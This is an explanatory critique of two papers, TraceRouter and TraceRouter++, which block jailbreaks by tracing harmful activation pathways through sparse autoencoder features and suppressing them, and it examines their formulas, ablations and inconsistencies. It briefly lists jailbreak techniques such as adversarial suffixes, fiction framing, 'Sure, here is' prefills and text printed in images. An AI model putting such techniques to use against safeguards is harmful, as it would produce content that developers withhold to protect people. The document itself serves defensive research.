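# Blocking jailbreaks by tracing and suppressing harmful pathways inside foundation models with sparse autoencoders

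## What the defence claims and the concepts it uses

TraceRouter is a method for defending AI models against jailbreaks, which are inputs built to make a model produce content its developers trained it to withhold. It acts inside the model while the model runs. *TraceRouter* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) claims that harmful meaning moves through a model along a particular set of internal values, that this set can be traced from an early layer to the later ones, and that changing only those values blocks the harmful output with little loss of the model's other abilities. *TraceRouter++* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the claim and most of the procedure but changes the traced values in a different way.

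Developers more often protect a model by altering its weights, the fixed numbers that training produces. They fine-tune it to refuse, or edit the weights so that it loses a concept. Shi and colleagues object that such changes tend to be expensive and can damage unrelated skills. Their method, TraceRouter++, leaves the weights alone, though it needs some one-off preparation for each model architecture. They apply it to every input, with no detector to pick out the harmful ones first, so a request for a cake recipe passes through the same altered values as a request for a poison. This makes their claim that the method does little damage to other abilities especially important.

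### Layers, attention and the three kinds of model

Every model in the two papers contains a transformer, a type of neural network that cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a list of numbers. The network passes these lists through a stack of layers, and each layer revises them. LLaMA3-8B, one of the language models the authors use, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token. The list that a layer computes for a given input is an activation, and one entry in the list is a coordinate. (The TraceRouter papers use the word "neuron" for a coordinate.)

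Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes weights over the tokens available to that token. The weights sum to one and set the proportion of information taken from each. In the phrase "a violent man", a layer may give "violent" a large weight when it updates the list of numbers for "man". Each layer runs several of these computations in parallel, in units called heads.

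A language model uses such a stack to predict the next token, appends the prediction to the text and repeats. A vision-language model adds an image encoder and a module that converts the encoder's output into lists of the same form as those for text tokens, so that the language model can process picture and text together. A text-to-image diffusion model, such as Stable Diffusion 1.4, instead starts from random noise and removes the noise in steps, while a separate text encoder turns the prompt into numbers that steer each step. The authors tested mostly small open models, well short of the current frontier.

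Jailbreaks vary with the type of model. Against a language model, an attacker may append a string of odd characters found by automatic search, present the request as fiction, or begin the model's answer with words such as "Sure, here is" so that the model continues from them. Against a vision-language model, the attacker can put the forbidden instruction in an image as printed text. The term is used more loosely for image generators, because a diffusion model does not refuse requests. An attack on one succeeds when the picture contains nudity or violence that a safeguard should have kept out.

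### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

A model layer with 4,096 coordinates appears to hold many more than 4,096 meanings. The usual explanation is superposition, in which each meaning has its own direction, a fixed pattern across many coordinates, and the directions overlap. The overlap causes little interference as long as few meanings are active at once, but it means that a single coordinate helps represent several meanings.

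A toy example with two coordinates and three meanings shows the consequence. Meaning *a* has the direction (1, 0), *b* has (0.6, 0.8) and *c* has (−0.8, 0.6). An input in which only *b* is present, with strength 5, gives the activation h = (3, 4). We read off how strongly a meaning is present by multiplying the activation by the meaning's direction, entry by entry, and adding the results. For *b*, this gives 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. Suppose an engineer assumes that the first coordinate stands for *a* and sets it to zero to remove *a*, even though *a* is not present in this input. The activation becomes (0, 4). This weakens *b*, whose reading drops from 5 to 3.2, and introduces *c*, whose reading rises from 0 to 2.4.

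A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to recover these directions from data. It has a single hidden layer, wider than the activation itself, and performs two steps:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

h′ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here h is the activation, with d coordinates, and z is the hidden layer, with m entries, where m is larger than d. W_enc and W_dec are weight matrices, b_enc and b_dec are offsets, and σ is a function, commonly one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of z gives the strength of one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction in activation space. Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to bring the reconstruction h′ close to h, usually by minimising the squared distance between them, while a constraint keeps most entries of z at zero. Without that constraint, the wide hidden layer could copy the activation without learning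 useful features.

In older SAEs the constraint is a penalty on the total size of z. The Top-K variant, which both TraceRouter papers use, imposes it directly by keeping the K largest entries and setting all others to zero. In the toy case, with the three directions as the rows of W_enc and the columns of W_dec, and with zero offsets, h = (3, 4) gives W_enc h = (3, 5, 0). If σ only removes negative numbers, it leaves this vector unchanged, and the decoder incorrectly returns 3 × (1, 0) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (6, 4). The error arises because *a* looks active only through its direction's overlap with that of *b*. With K = 1 the hidden layer becomes (0, 5, 0) and the decoder returns exactly (3, 4). An SAE without the Top-K rule could learn a negative offset that cancels the false 3, but it would then underestimate *a* whenever *a* really was present.

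Shi and colleagues train their SAE with the squared-error objective and report 3,072 features, four times the number of activation coordinates. That implies activations with 768 coordinates, which is the width of the text encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4 but not of LLaMA3-8B. The papers use K for the number of entries the SAE keeps, for the number of harmful features the method selects, and later for the number of coordinates it selects.

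An SAE's features come without labels, and TraceRouter automates the work of finding which ones respond to harmful prompts, among other steps. It then converts those features back into coordinates of the original activation, and from then on it selects and alters coordinates. The published formulas imply that the problem in the toy case can return here, because a coordinate chosen for its part in a harmful feature may also carry part of a harmless one.

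### Circuits and interventions

Interpretability researchers call a group of model components, together with the connections among them, a circuit if they jointly carry out an identifiable piece of behaviour. Observing a component is not enough to show that it belongs to a circuit. A coordinate may rise on every harmful prompt merely because such prompts share vocabulary, even if it has no effect on the model's behaviour. Better evidence comes from an intervention, in which the researcher overwrites the coordinate, lets the rest of the model run, and compares the result with an unmodified run.

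*Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) borrows the notation of causal inference for such experiments. In this notation, do(o = o − v) means that the experimenter subtracts a vector v from the output o of an attention head, which alters the signal that everything downstream receives. A local version subtracts v only from the input of one later head. The paper studies a well-known circuit for indirect object identification, the task of completing "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The heads in this circuit form a lattice with alternative routes through it, so if the experimenter cuts one route, another may carry the same information. This is a reason for a defence to act on more than one component, but it also complicates the tracing step. A later coordinate that receives harmful information by two routes may hardly change when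 the experimenter cuts one of them, and the method could then miss it.

TraceRouter's tracing step is a simpler method related to two older techniques, activation patching and causal tracing. In activation patching, a researcher runs a model on two prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "The Colosseum is in the city of", and copies one activation from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run. If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, that activation carries information about which building the sentence concerns. In causal tracing, the researcher adds noise to the tokens that name the subject until the model loses the right answer, then restores the clean activations at one layer and token at a time and records which restorations bring the answer back. This shows which layers and tokens the information passes through.

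In patching experiments, researchers restore or copy values that the model computed on a real prompt. TraceRouter instead uses zero ablation, which sets the chosen coordinates to zero and measures what changes later in the model. This takes little compute and needs no second prompt, but a coordinate may never be zero in normal use, so some of the later change may come from the unusual state rather than the missing information. Shi and colleagues acknowledge in TraceRouter++ that a rigorous analysis would substitute activations resampled from other inputs, but they defend zero ablation as a workable approximation at this scale. Patching experiments also usually measure the effect on the model's answer, whereas TraceRouter measures the effect on activations in later layers.

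### The locality hypothesis and the path hypothesis

Shi and colleagues present their work as a correction to the "locality hypothesis", their name for the assumption that a harmful concept is located in a few isolated coordinates or features that a defence can switch off. They attribute this assumption to most existing defences that act inside a model, including a 2025 method by He and colleagues that erases a concept from an image generator through a single neuron, and the 2023 work of Zou and colleagues on representation engineering. The description fits the single-neuron method but seems less fair to representation engineering, which works with directions in activation space that usually involve many coordinates.

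They object to local defences for two reasons. Harmful meaning can reach the output by a route that the defence did not touch, which they call "semantic escape", and switching off a coordinate that represents several meanings damages harmless behaviour. They propose instead the "path-level representation hypothesis", that sensitive meanings are "encoded and propagated through specific neural paths". TraceRouter++ renames this the "routing-level representation hypothesis" and keeps much the same content.

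The two hypotheses are more alike than their names suggest. In these papers, a path is the set of coordinates that the method selects layer by layer after its starting point. Within each layer, the method still treats a few selected coordinates as carrying harmful meaning and leaves the others alone. The difference is that it no longer assumes acting at one place in the model is enough.

Some of the cited support is thin. Both papers cite neuroscience, including work on brain circuits for social behaviour, which offers an analogy but no evidence about transformers. For the claim that harmful concepts travel across layers, Shi and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Arditi and colleagues, *Refusal in language models is mediated by a single direction*. A single direction can span many coordinates and persist through many layers, so that paper doesn't contradict the claim, but it is an odd source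 to cite for branching circuits.

In both papers, the authors test this more directly by comparing an intervention on the source coordinates alone with one on the whole path, and the whole path does better. But acting on the whole path also alters more of the model, so part of the gain could come from the amount of editing rather than the choice of coordinates. The authors therefore add a control in which they alter randomly chosen paths, and it does far worse than altering the traced one. This is good evidence that the selection matters. However, a random control cannot settle whether the selected coordinates form a path in the stronger sense, with those in each layer passing harmful content to those in the next.

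### The two papers

The preprint of *TraceRouter* is dated January 30, 2026, and its eight authors work in Sydney, Nanjing and Singapore. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) later accepted the paper for its 2026 meeting. The abstract on the conference's page is identical to the preprint's, including the promise that the code "will be publicly released". The page adds a summary for lay readers, which compares older defences to shutting down a large part of a machine at the sight of a spark, and TraceRouter to cutting only the dangerous wires. This comparison and the paper's phrase "physically severs" can mislead, because the method multiplies certain numbers by a factor while the model runs and leaves every connection in place. The summary also describes TraceRouter as "a research-stage method" whose results "need broader replication".

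TraceRouter++ followed later in 2026. Shi and colleagues describe it as an extension of TraceRouter, and five of its eight authors also wrote the earlier paper, so it is not an independent replication. They cite TraceRouter as a preprint and name no journal or conference for the new paper. Two passages refer to tables "in this response letter", which suggests that they had revised the text for reviewers. TraceRouter++ adds several tests, including a measure of over-refusal (how often a model turns down harmless requests) and an adaptive attack, in which the attacker optimises the jailbreak against the defended model itself.

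Both versions run in three stages. The first stage *discovers* the source by comparing harmful prompts with harmless counterparts to find the onset layer, where harmful meaning first stands out in the attention weights. An SAE at that layer is then used to pick the features that harmful prompts activate most distinctively. The second stage *traces* the path by setting the corresponding coordinates to zero and ranking the coordinates of later layers by a feature influence score, which combines how often and how strongly a coordinate is active with how much it changes. In the third stage, TraceRouter *disconnects* the path by scaling its coordinates down or reversing their sign, while TraceRouter++ *realigns* it by moving each coordinate from the values typical of harmful prompts to those typical of harmless ones.

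## Choosing the starting layer and the harmful features

An engineer applying TraceRouter to a new model first chooses a starting layer, then the SAE features in that layer that best distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. The engineer makes both choices once, before deploying the defended model. Shi and colleagues keep this stage almost unchanged in TraceRouter++, but the two papers' test results conflict on which of its settings matter.

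### The onset-layer score

The method starts with pairs of prompts that differ mainly in whether they are harmful, such as "a photo of a violent man in a park" and "a photo of a friendly man in a park". In the harmful prompt, "violent" is the sensitive modifier, "man" is the target noun, and the other tokens count as unrelated. At every layer *l*, the method computes two quantities from the attention weights.

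Sensitive attention (SA) is the average weight between the modifiers and the nouns:

SA(l) = mean of Ā_ij over all modifiers i and target nouns j

Ā is the layer's table of attention weights, averaged over its heads. Contextual disturbance (CD) measures how far attention changes elsewhere in the sentence when the harmless prompt replaces the harmful one:

CD(l) = mean over unrelated tokens t of ‖Â_harmful(t) − Â_benign(t)‖₁

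Â(t) is the row of weights for token t, scaled to sum to one, and the double bars add up the absolute changes along that row. If "park" gives 0.1 less of its weight to "man" and 0.1 more to "photo", it contributes 0.2. The sensitivity score (SS) is the difference between the two quantities, averaged over all N pairs:

SS(l) = mean over the N pairs of [SA(l) − CD(l)]

The subtraction is there because changing the wording can shift attention throughout a sentence. A layer scores well if the modifier and noun are strongly linked and attention in the rest of the sentence shifts little.

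The onset layer is the first local peak of SS, meaning the earliest layer that scores higher than its neighbours. If SS is 0.08 at layer 2, 0.25 at layer 3, 0.20 at layer 4 and 0.40 at layer 9, the method picks layer 3, even though layer 9 scores highest. Shi and colleagues prefer the early peak because harmful meaning may already have spread through the model by the time the score reaches its maximum. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, they find the first peak at block 3 of the text encoder's 12 blocks.

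The formula isolates harm less than its name suggests, because CD compares the harmful prompt with its harmless counterpart but SA comes from the harmful prompt alone. The link between "friendly" and "man" might be just as strong as the link between "violent" and "man", and SS would not reflect this. The first peak could therefore mark the layer where a model starts to connect adjectives with nouns, whether or not the pairing is harmful. A simple check would be to compute SA for the harmless prompts too and subtract it from the SA for the harmful ones.

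### Two difficulties with the score

The score requires the harm to be expressed as a modifier and a noun. This suits image prompts, where a word such as "naked" or "bloody" often makes the prompt harmful, but works less well for jailbreaks of language models. In "write a tutorial on how to make a bomb", the harm lies in the noun and the request, with no sensitive adjective to label. A string of odd characters found by automatic search has no grammar, and an instruction printed inside an image supplies no text tokens for the harmful words. Neither paper explains how to label prompts like these.

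This problem is less serious than it seems, because the labelled prompts are used only to choose a layer. A layer found with simple phrases could still be a good place to intercept a complicated jailbreak, but that is an assumption about how the model works, and the score cannot confirm it.

The other difficulty is that language models, and the text encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4, use causal masking, which lets each token draw information only from itself and earlier tokens. In the usual notation, row i of the attention table holds the weights that token i assigns to the others. "Violent" comes before "man", so it cannot draw on "man", and Ā_ij for this pair is zero at every layer. SS would then reduce to −CD, and its first peak would only mark a layer where the change of wording disturbs the unrelated tokens relatively little.

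Under the opposite convention, the entry holds the weight that "man" assigns to "violent", and the score works as intended. The papers do not state which convention they follow. Their phrase "attention from sensitive modifiers to target entity nouns" fits either, since "from" could refer to the token that attends or to the token that supplies the information. Shi and colleagues report positive coefficients of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) for SS, which hints indirectly that they use the convention under which the score works. If SS were equal to −CD, the mean would be negative and so would the coefficient, unless they dropped the sign.

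Causal masking also affects CD under the usual notation. The words "a photo of a" come before the word that changes, so their attention is the same in both prompts and they add zero to CD. Moving "in a park" to the start of the sentence would therefore lower CD while hardly changing the meaning.

### Tests of the starting layer

Shi and colleagues ran five groups of harmful prompts through a 12-layer model to check whether the choice of layer depends on the prompts. The score's coefficient of variation was lowest at layer 3, at 0.0232, compared with 0.0285 at layer 1 and 0.0451 at layer 10, so the score is repeatable at the layer they chose. This doesn't show that the layer is specially connected with harm, since a layer that links adjectives to nouns in general would presumably give stable scores too.

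A more direct approach is to test the defence from different starting layers. Both papers compare the first local peak with the global peak and a layer chosen by a fixed threshold on the score. They measure the defence success rate (DSR), the share of attack attempts that yield no harmful output. TraceRouter++ reports results for LLaMA3-8B, the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5-7B and Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table in the first paper doesn't list a model.

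| Starting layer | TraceRouter, model not named | TraceRouter++, LLaMA3-8B | TraceRouter++, LLaVA-1.5-7B | TraceRouter++, Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First local peak | 99.20% | 99.5% | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| Global peak | 63.69% | 84.8% | 78.4% | 98.3% |
| Fixed threshold | 63.59% | 80.8% | 74.4% | 96.5% |
| No defence | not given | 63.2% | 49.0% | 82.2% |

The unnamed model is probably Stable Diffusion 1.4, because 99.20% matches the paper's main result for that model on prompts that tend to produce nudity. If so, the two papers conflict sharply. In the first, starting at the global peak is worse than no defence and worse than suppressing randomly chosen coordinates, which gives 68.7%. In the second, starting there lowers the result by one percentage point.

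The gap may come partly from how the papers alter the traced coordinates. TraceRouter reverses their sign in its image experiments, which can do real damage if the coordinates are wrong. The realignment in TraceRouter++ is gentler. Applied to random coordinates, it leaves Stable Diffusion at 84.7%, slightly above the undefended model. With coordinates traced from the global peak, it reaches 98.3%, so that peak must still lead to useful coordinates. This is hard to reconcile with TraceRouter's claim that intervening at the first peak is "essential".

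*Concept Steerers* (Kim and Ghadiyaram, 2025) gives another reason to doubt that image generators need an early starting layer. It trained an SAE on layer 10 of the same 12-layer text encoder and used it to steer images away from nudity. On I2P, a set of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, only 0.36% of attempts produced nudity, compared with 17.8% for the undefended model. A late layer evidently worked well enough, although the SAE's training data included I2P prompts, which may make the result look better than it is, and the steering method differs from TraceRouter's.

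For the language and vision-language models, the evidence in TraceRouter++ favours starting at the first peak, which scores about 15 and 21 percentage points higher, respectively, than starting at the global peak. But a later start leaves fewer layers for the method to alter, so the lower score may reflect a smaller intervention as well as a worse starting point. TraceRouter++ also tests only three rules for choosing a layer. Measuring the DSR for every possible starting layer would show whether the first peak is the best place to start or merely better than the two alternatives.

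### Ranking the features

Once the onset layer is fixed, the method passes its activations through the SAE and gives every feature *m* a weighted frequency score (WFS):

WFS(m) = f(m) × μ(m)

Here f is how often the feature is active and μ is its mean size. The method computes this once for harmful prompts and once for harmless ones, then takes the difference:

ΔWFS(m) = WFS_harmful(m) − WFS_benign(m)

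The K features with the largest differences go forward to the tracing stage. Three invented features show what the ranking rewards:

| Feature | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts | ΔWFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | active on 60%, mean size 2.0 (WFS 1.20) | active on 10%, mean size 1.0 (WFS 0.10) | 1.10 |
| B | active on 95%, mean size 3.0 (WFS 2.85) | active on 90%, mean size 2.5 (WFS 2.25) | 0.60 |
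| C | active on 5%, mean size 4.0 (WFS 0.20) | never active (WFS 0) | 0.20 |

Feature C is the only one that never responds to a harmless prompt, but it ranks last. It might respond to nerve agents, a topic that appears in few of the harmful prompts. Feature B is active on nearly every prompt and might just respond to requests for instructions, but it ranks second because it activates slightly more strongly on harmful prompts. With K = 2, the method would keep B and drop C.

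If μ covers only the cases where a feature is active, f × μ is the feature's average activation over all prompts, with inactive cases counted as zero. (Shi and colleagues define μ that way for ordinary coordinates but do not spell it out for SAE features.) ΔWFS is then a difference between two averages, so a rare feature scores low however exclusive it is to harmful prompts. This should matter least when all the harmful prompts concern one topic, such as nudity, and more for language models, where one set may mix weapons, fraud and malware. *Concept Steerers* instead finds its features by encoding a phrase that names the concept, while *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses a statistical test on features that change when a jailbreak surrounds a harmful request.

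ΔWFS also depends on the scale of each feature. If a feature's activations double while its decoder column halves in length, its contribution to the reconstruction stays the same but its ΔWFS doubles. SAE developers can prevent this by fixing every decoder column at length one, as Kim and Ghadiyaram do. Shi and colleagues mention no such constraint, so the position of some features in their ranking may be partly due to scale.

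To set K, both papers plot the scores in descending order and look for the elbow, the point just before the curve drops steeply. If the scores were 9, 8, 7.5, 2 and 1.8, K would be 3. Both papers plot WFS for this step, even though they rank the features by ΔWFS. The two orders can differ. For example, feature B has by far the highest WFS on harmful prompts, but feature A has the higher ΔWFS. Neither paper reports its value of K.

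### The number of features and the width of the SAE

TraceRouter++ separately tests K and the SAE's expansion factor, which is the number of features divided by the number of activation coordinates. The default in both tests is the elbow value of K with an expansion factor of 4. The last column gives the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which here measures how much the defended model's images differ from the original model's on harmless prompts, so lower is better.

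| Setting in TraceRouter++ | DSR, LLaMA3-8B | DSR, LLaVA-1.5-7B | DSR, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | FID, Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default (K, 4 times) | 99.5% | 99.4% | 99.3% | 8.62 |
| K/2 | 88.6% | 81.6% | 96.3% | 5.74 |
| 2K | 99.2% | 95.8% | 97.9% | 12.92 |
| 2 times expansion | 88.4% | 77.2% | 88.9% | 11.49 |
| 6 times expansion | 91.4% | 82.0% | 89.8% | 10.51 |
| 8 times expansion | 93.8% | 76.4% | 88.1% | 13.07 |

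Halving K, the number of features, makes the defence miss more attacks but disturb harmless images less. Doubling K brings no benefit. It raises the FID by half, lowers LLaMA3-8B's accuracy on a general knowledge test from 71.1% to 70.9%, and weakens the defence of LLaVA-1.5-7B by 3.6 points. The weaker defence suggests that the additional features do not simply encode the same harmful content more weakly.

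It is hard to say how much of this comes from the choice of features, because K also sets how many coordinates the method selects in each later layer. If the authors changed both together, K/2 means a smaller edit throughout the model as well as fewer features at the start.

The papers disagree most about the expansion factor. TraceRouter varied it from 16 to 128, and DSR on Stable Diffusion 1.4 stayed between 98.8% and 99.2%. The paper concludes that the method is insensitive to SAE size and needs little tuning. In TraceRouter++, raising the expansion factor from 4 to 6 removes more than half of the defence's improvement over the undefended Stable Diffusion model, and at 8 the DSR is 88.1%. The standard deviations over five runs are below one percentage point, so variation between runs does not explain the drop.

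Feature splitting could explain a drop at high expansion, but not the difference between the two papers. A wider SAE tends to split one broad feature into several narrow ones, so a fixed K would capture less of the harmful content. The first paper's SAEs are at least twice as wide as any in the second, so they should do worse still, but they do not. Nor is one paper's intervention less sensitive to poor choices in general. On Stable Diffusion, the first paper's version works at any SAE width but apparently fails at the wrong layer, whereas the second paper's is sensitive to width but not to layer.

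The paper says only that the researchers "re-tune" the SAE for the new method. A factor of 4 gives the best result on all three models, by 5.7 to 17.4 points over the next best setting, which is also curious given how much the models differ in size and purpose.

The first paper gives 4 as its expansion factor, but its test of different factors starts at 16. The row for 32 (99.2% DSR and a score of 31.27 for how well images match their prompts) is identical to the paper's main result. This could be a coincidence, since the rows are so similar, or the main result could come from an SAE eight times wider than the one the paper describes.

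### Training the SAE

In both papers, Shi and colleagues train the SAE with an expansion factor of 4, the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.0004, batches of 4,096, and a loss that measures only reconstruction error. The stated width of 3,072 features fits Stable Diffusion's text encoder. The same factor would give 16,384 features for LLaMA3-8B, but neither paper describes a separate SAE for the language models. Each new architecture needs its own SAE and tracing, though image generators that share a frozen text encoder can share both.

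The SAE that *Concept Steerers* uses to remove unsafe content works on the same text encoder as TraceRouter's and has the same width, learning rate and batch size. Kim and Ghadiyaram report that it keeps 32 features active at a time and was trained for 10,000 steps on 400 million tokens. The TraceRouter papers give none of these three figures for their own SAEs.

Kim and Ghadiyaram also add a second term to the loss to revive "dead" features, which have stopped responding to any input. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) says the usual SAE loss includes a term like this, which addresses either dead features or sparsity. A Top-K SAE needs no term for sparsity, but it can still accumulate dead features, which reduce the number of meanings it can separate.

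In TraceRouter++, Shi and colleagues report that SAE training takes only 7.25 seconds on one NVIDIA A6000 GPU. The reported memory use, about 15,357 MiB, is about what LLaMA3-8B needs when stored at two bytes per parameter. An SAE for that model with 16,384 features would have 67 million encoder weights and need about 134 million operations to encode one activation. Even if the GPU did nothing but encode at its peak speed of around 155 trillion operations per second, it could process only about 8 million activations in 7.25 seconds, or 2% of the number of tokens in *Concept Steerers*. The real number was probably much lower, since training also involves decoding and updating the weights.

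Both papers call the resulting features "interpretable", which normally means that researchers can say what a feature responds to and check that description against new inputs. The first paper labels one feature "nudity" in a diagram of a traced path, but neither paper reports which prompts activate the selected features most, how many features are dead, or how accurately the SAE reconstructs activations. Given these omissions and the short training, there is little reason to think that each selected feature has a single clear meaning. There is more direct evidence that the features respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts, because the method selects them for that difference.

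That may be enough for a working defence, because TraceRouter uses the SAE only to choose coordinates and never feeds its reconstruction back into the running model, so a poor reconstruction cannot by itself spoil the model's output. The method may not need an SAE at all. An engineer could compute the difference between the harmful and harmless averages for each coordinate directly and start the trace from the coordinates with the largest differences. Neither paper compares this approach with using an SAE, so the first paper's finding that SAE width makes no difference could mean either that the features are robust or that the SAE contributes little to the choice of coordinates.

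## Tracing the features' influence through later layers

After identifying an onset layer and a set of features that activate more on harmful prompts, TraceRouter and TraceRouter++ use the same procedure to find the coordinates in later layers that depend on those features. The result determines which values the defence alters in the running model.

### From features back to coordinates

The features belong to the SAE, which plays no part in the defended model, so the method has to translate them into coordinates. It multiplies the SAE's decoder matrix by the selected features:

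Z_proj = W_dec · m_sens

Z_proj has one entry for each coordinate of the activation. The method keeps the coordinates whose entries are largest in absolute value and treats them as the sources of the harmful content.

The formula's multiplication needs a number for each feature in the set m_sens, but Shi and colleagues don't specify these numbers in either paper. The choice can change the ranking of the coordinates. For example, two features might have the directions (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (−0.8, 0, 0.6). If each feature gets the number 1, the product is the sum of the directions, (0, 0.6, 0.6), and the first coordinate cancels out even though it is the largest part of both. If the numbers are the features' average activations, say 3 and 1, the product is (1.6, 1.8, 0.6) and the first coordinate ranks second.

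The translation also loses the SAE's separation between meanings. In the earlier toy case, meaning *b* had the direction (0.6, 0.8) and *c* had (−0.8, 0.6). Suppose *b* is harmful and *c* is not. The largest coordinate of *b* is the second, so the method would set that coordinate to zero. If an input contains only *b*, with strength 5, the activation changes from (3, 4) to (3, 0) and the reading for *b* falls from 5 to 1.8, so more than a third of the harmful meaning remains. If an input contains only *c*, with the same strength, the activation changes from (−4, 3) to (−4, 0) and the reading for the harmless meaning falls from 5 to 3.2.

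Subtracting the feature itself would avoid both problems. It would remove *b* completely from the first input and leave the second, where *b* is inactive, unchanged. This requires running the SAE alongside the model. The extra computation is a real burden in a deployed defence but a minor one during tracing, which the engineer does once, offline. The method converts features to coordinates at the start, but it could instead trace from the features and convert only at the end.

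### Scoring the later coordinates

For every prompt in the tracing set, the method runs the model twice. The first run is normal. In the second, the method sets the source coordinates to zero at the onset layer and lets the rest of the model carry on from there. It stores all later activations from both runs and gives each later coordinate *m* a feature influence score (FIS):

FIS(m) = f(m) × μ(m) × Δ(m)

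Here f is the share of cases in which the coordinate is positive in the normal run, μ is its mean value in those cases, and Δ is the mean absolute difference between its values in the two runs. The path consists of the sources and the K highest-scoring coordinates in each later layer.

Two invented coordinates in the same layer show how the ranking works:

| Coordinate | f | μ | Δ | FIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
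| P | 0.9 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| Q | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.15 |

P outranks Q, although Q changes five times as much when the sources are set to zero. As in the ranking of SAE features, f × μ is an average activation, here with negative values counted as zero. FIS therefore amounts to average activity times dependence on the sources. This makes some sense for a defence, since altering a rarely active coordinate would achieve little. FIS is weaker as evidence of where harmful content goes, because a very active coordinate can score high while depending only slightly on the sources.

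The formula can miss changes in coordinates with negative values. A coordinate that sits at −3 on every harmful prompt and moves to −1 when the sources are set to zero has a Δ of 2, but its f is zero, so its FIS is zero too. SAE features are usually zero or positive, which is presumably why a similar formula worked for them, but the coordinates of a transformer's main activation vector take both signs. Their signs are also arbitrary. In LLaMA3-8B, an engineer could reverse the sign of one coordinate in that vector, adjust every weight that reads or writes it, and get exactly the same outputs, yet the coordinate's FIS could drop from the top of the ranking to zero.

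FIS also lacks the comparison with harmless prompts that the method uses to rank SAE features. Shi and colleagues describe the path as consisting of coordinates with scores "specific to sensitive prompts", but the formula doesn't enforce this. A coordinate that helps with grammar, is active on every prompt and draws partly on the source coordinates would score highly, and suppressing it would damage harmless text. TraceRouter++ has some protection against this at the next stage, since realignment should barely change a coordinate that takes the same values on harmful and harmless prompts.

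The trace is also complicated by the fact that each transformer layer adds its output to the vector it received, so a value persists until a later layer cancels it. If a source coordinate has the value 4 at the onset layer and the next layer adds 0.5, it reaches 4.5 in the normal run and about 0.5 in the altered one. Its Δ is about 4, although the next layer has done nothing with the information. The papers do not state whether the method reads its activations from this running total, but the width of their SAE is consistent with it. If it does, the source coordinates can carry a large Δ into every later layer, and part of the path may be the same few coordinates repeated. Neither paper reports how often this happens.

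Shi and colleagues report in TraceRouter++ that the procedure takes 0.09 seconds. The memory use reported with that figure suggests it refers to LLaMA3-8B. If so, their GPU could process at most about 870 tokens in that time at peak speed, enough for around 30 prompts of 15 tokens each to go through both runs. The timing may leave out some of the work, such as the normal runs. If it doesn't, the scores for more than 100,000 later coordinates rest on a small sample.

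### A path without measured connections

The trace intervenes only at the sources, so it cannot show that each selected coordinate passes harmful content to the next, as the word "path" suggests. Suppose zeroing the sources changes coordinate B in layer 5 and coordinate C in layer 6 by the same amount. B and C would get the same scores whether the sources affect B, which then affects C, or affect each of them separately.

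Both papers nevertheless show the path as a tree, with lines from coordinates in one layer to coordinates in the next. In the first paper, Shi and colleagues describe these lines as "strong causal connections (high FIS)", but FIS is defined only for single coordinates, not pairs. They also present the tree's sparseness as a finding, but it largely results from keeping only K coordinates per layer and omitting the rest from the diagram.

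Researchers can test a connection with path patching. They first record a component's altered value, for example from a run on a different prompt. They then let that value reach only one later component, hold everything else at its normal value, and measure the effect. In the example, they would feed B's altered value to C and keep C's other inputs normal. If C doesn't change, there is no connection from B to C. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* uses the same idea in its local interventions on attention heads.

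Path patching between single coordinates takes a lot of compute, because 50 coordinates in each of 28 layers give about 945,000 pairs in different layers to test. A defence can perhaps skip these tests, since it overwrites both B and C anyway. But they are necessary to support the claim that harmful meaning travels along specific routes.

A further gap lies between the path and the model's output, since a coordinate can change a great deal without affecting whether the model writes harmful text. In an appendix to the first paper, Shi and colleagues offer a proof that suppressing the path reduces harmful output. It approximates the reduction as

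λ × (gradient of the harmful-output loss) · (activation on the path)

where λ is the suppression factor, and the gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes with each coordinate. (In their notation, a higher loss means more harmful output.) The intervention reduces harm only if the product of the last two terms is positive. The proof assumes that it is, on the grounds that FIS is proportional to the change in output. No output appears in the formula for FIS, however, so the proof takes for granted the very thing it needs to establish.

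### Sparse feature circuits

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, developed a method that uses similar materials but keeps the SAE features as its units of analysis and scores them by their effect on the output. They applied it to Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters, and tested it mainly on subject-verb agreement.

They choose a pair of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and an output measure, here the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". A feature's effect is the change in this measure when the researcher patches the feature's value from the second prompt into the run on the first. Testing every feature this way would take far too many runs, so Marks and colleagues estimate the effects:

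estimated effect = (gradient of the measure with respect to the feature) × (value on the second prompt − value on the first)

Two normal runs and one backward pass, the computation that produces the gradients, give an estimate for every feature at once. This estimate tends to be too small in the earliest layers, so their experiments use a slower version that combines gradients from ten points between the two values. They estimate the effects of connections between features in a similar way and discard connections whose effects fall below a threshold. They also keep the part of each activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, between 1% and 15% of the variance, as a separate component of the circuit, whereas TraceRouter ignores what its own SAE misses.

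If the second value is zero, this estimate becomes the gradient times the activation with the sign reversed, which is the quantity whose sign the proof in the TraceRouter appendix assumes. An engineer could calculate it for each coordinate with a backward pass and rank the coordinates by the result. This would require a measure of harmful output. For a language model, the probability of a harmful reply's opening words would be a reasonable start.

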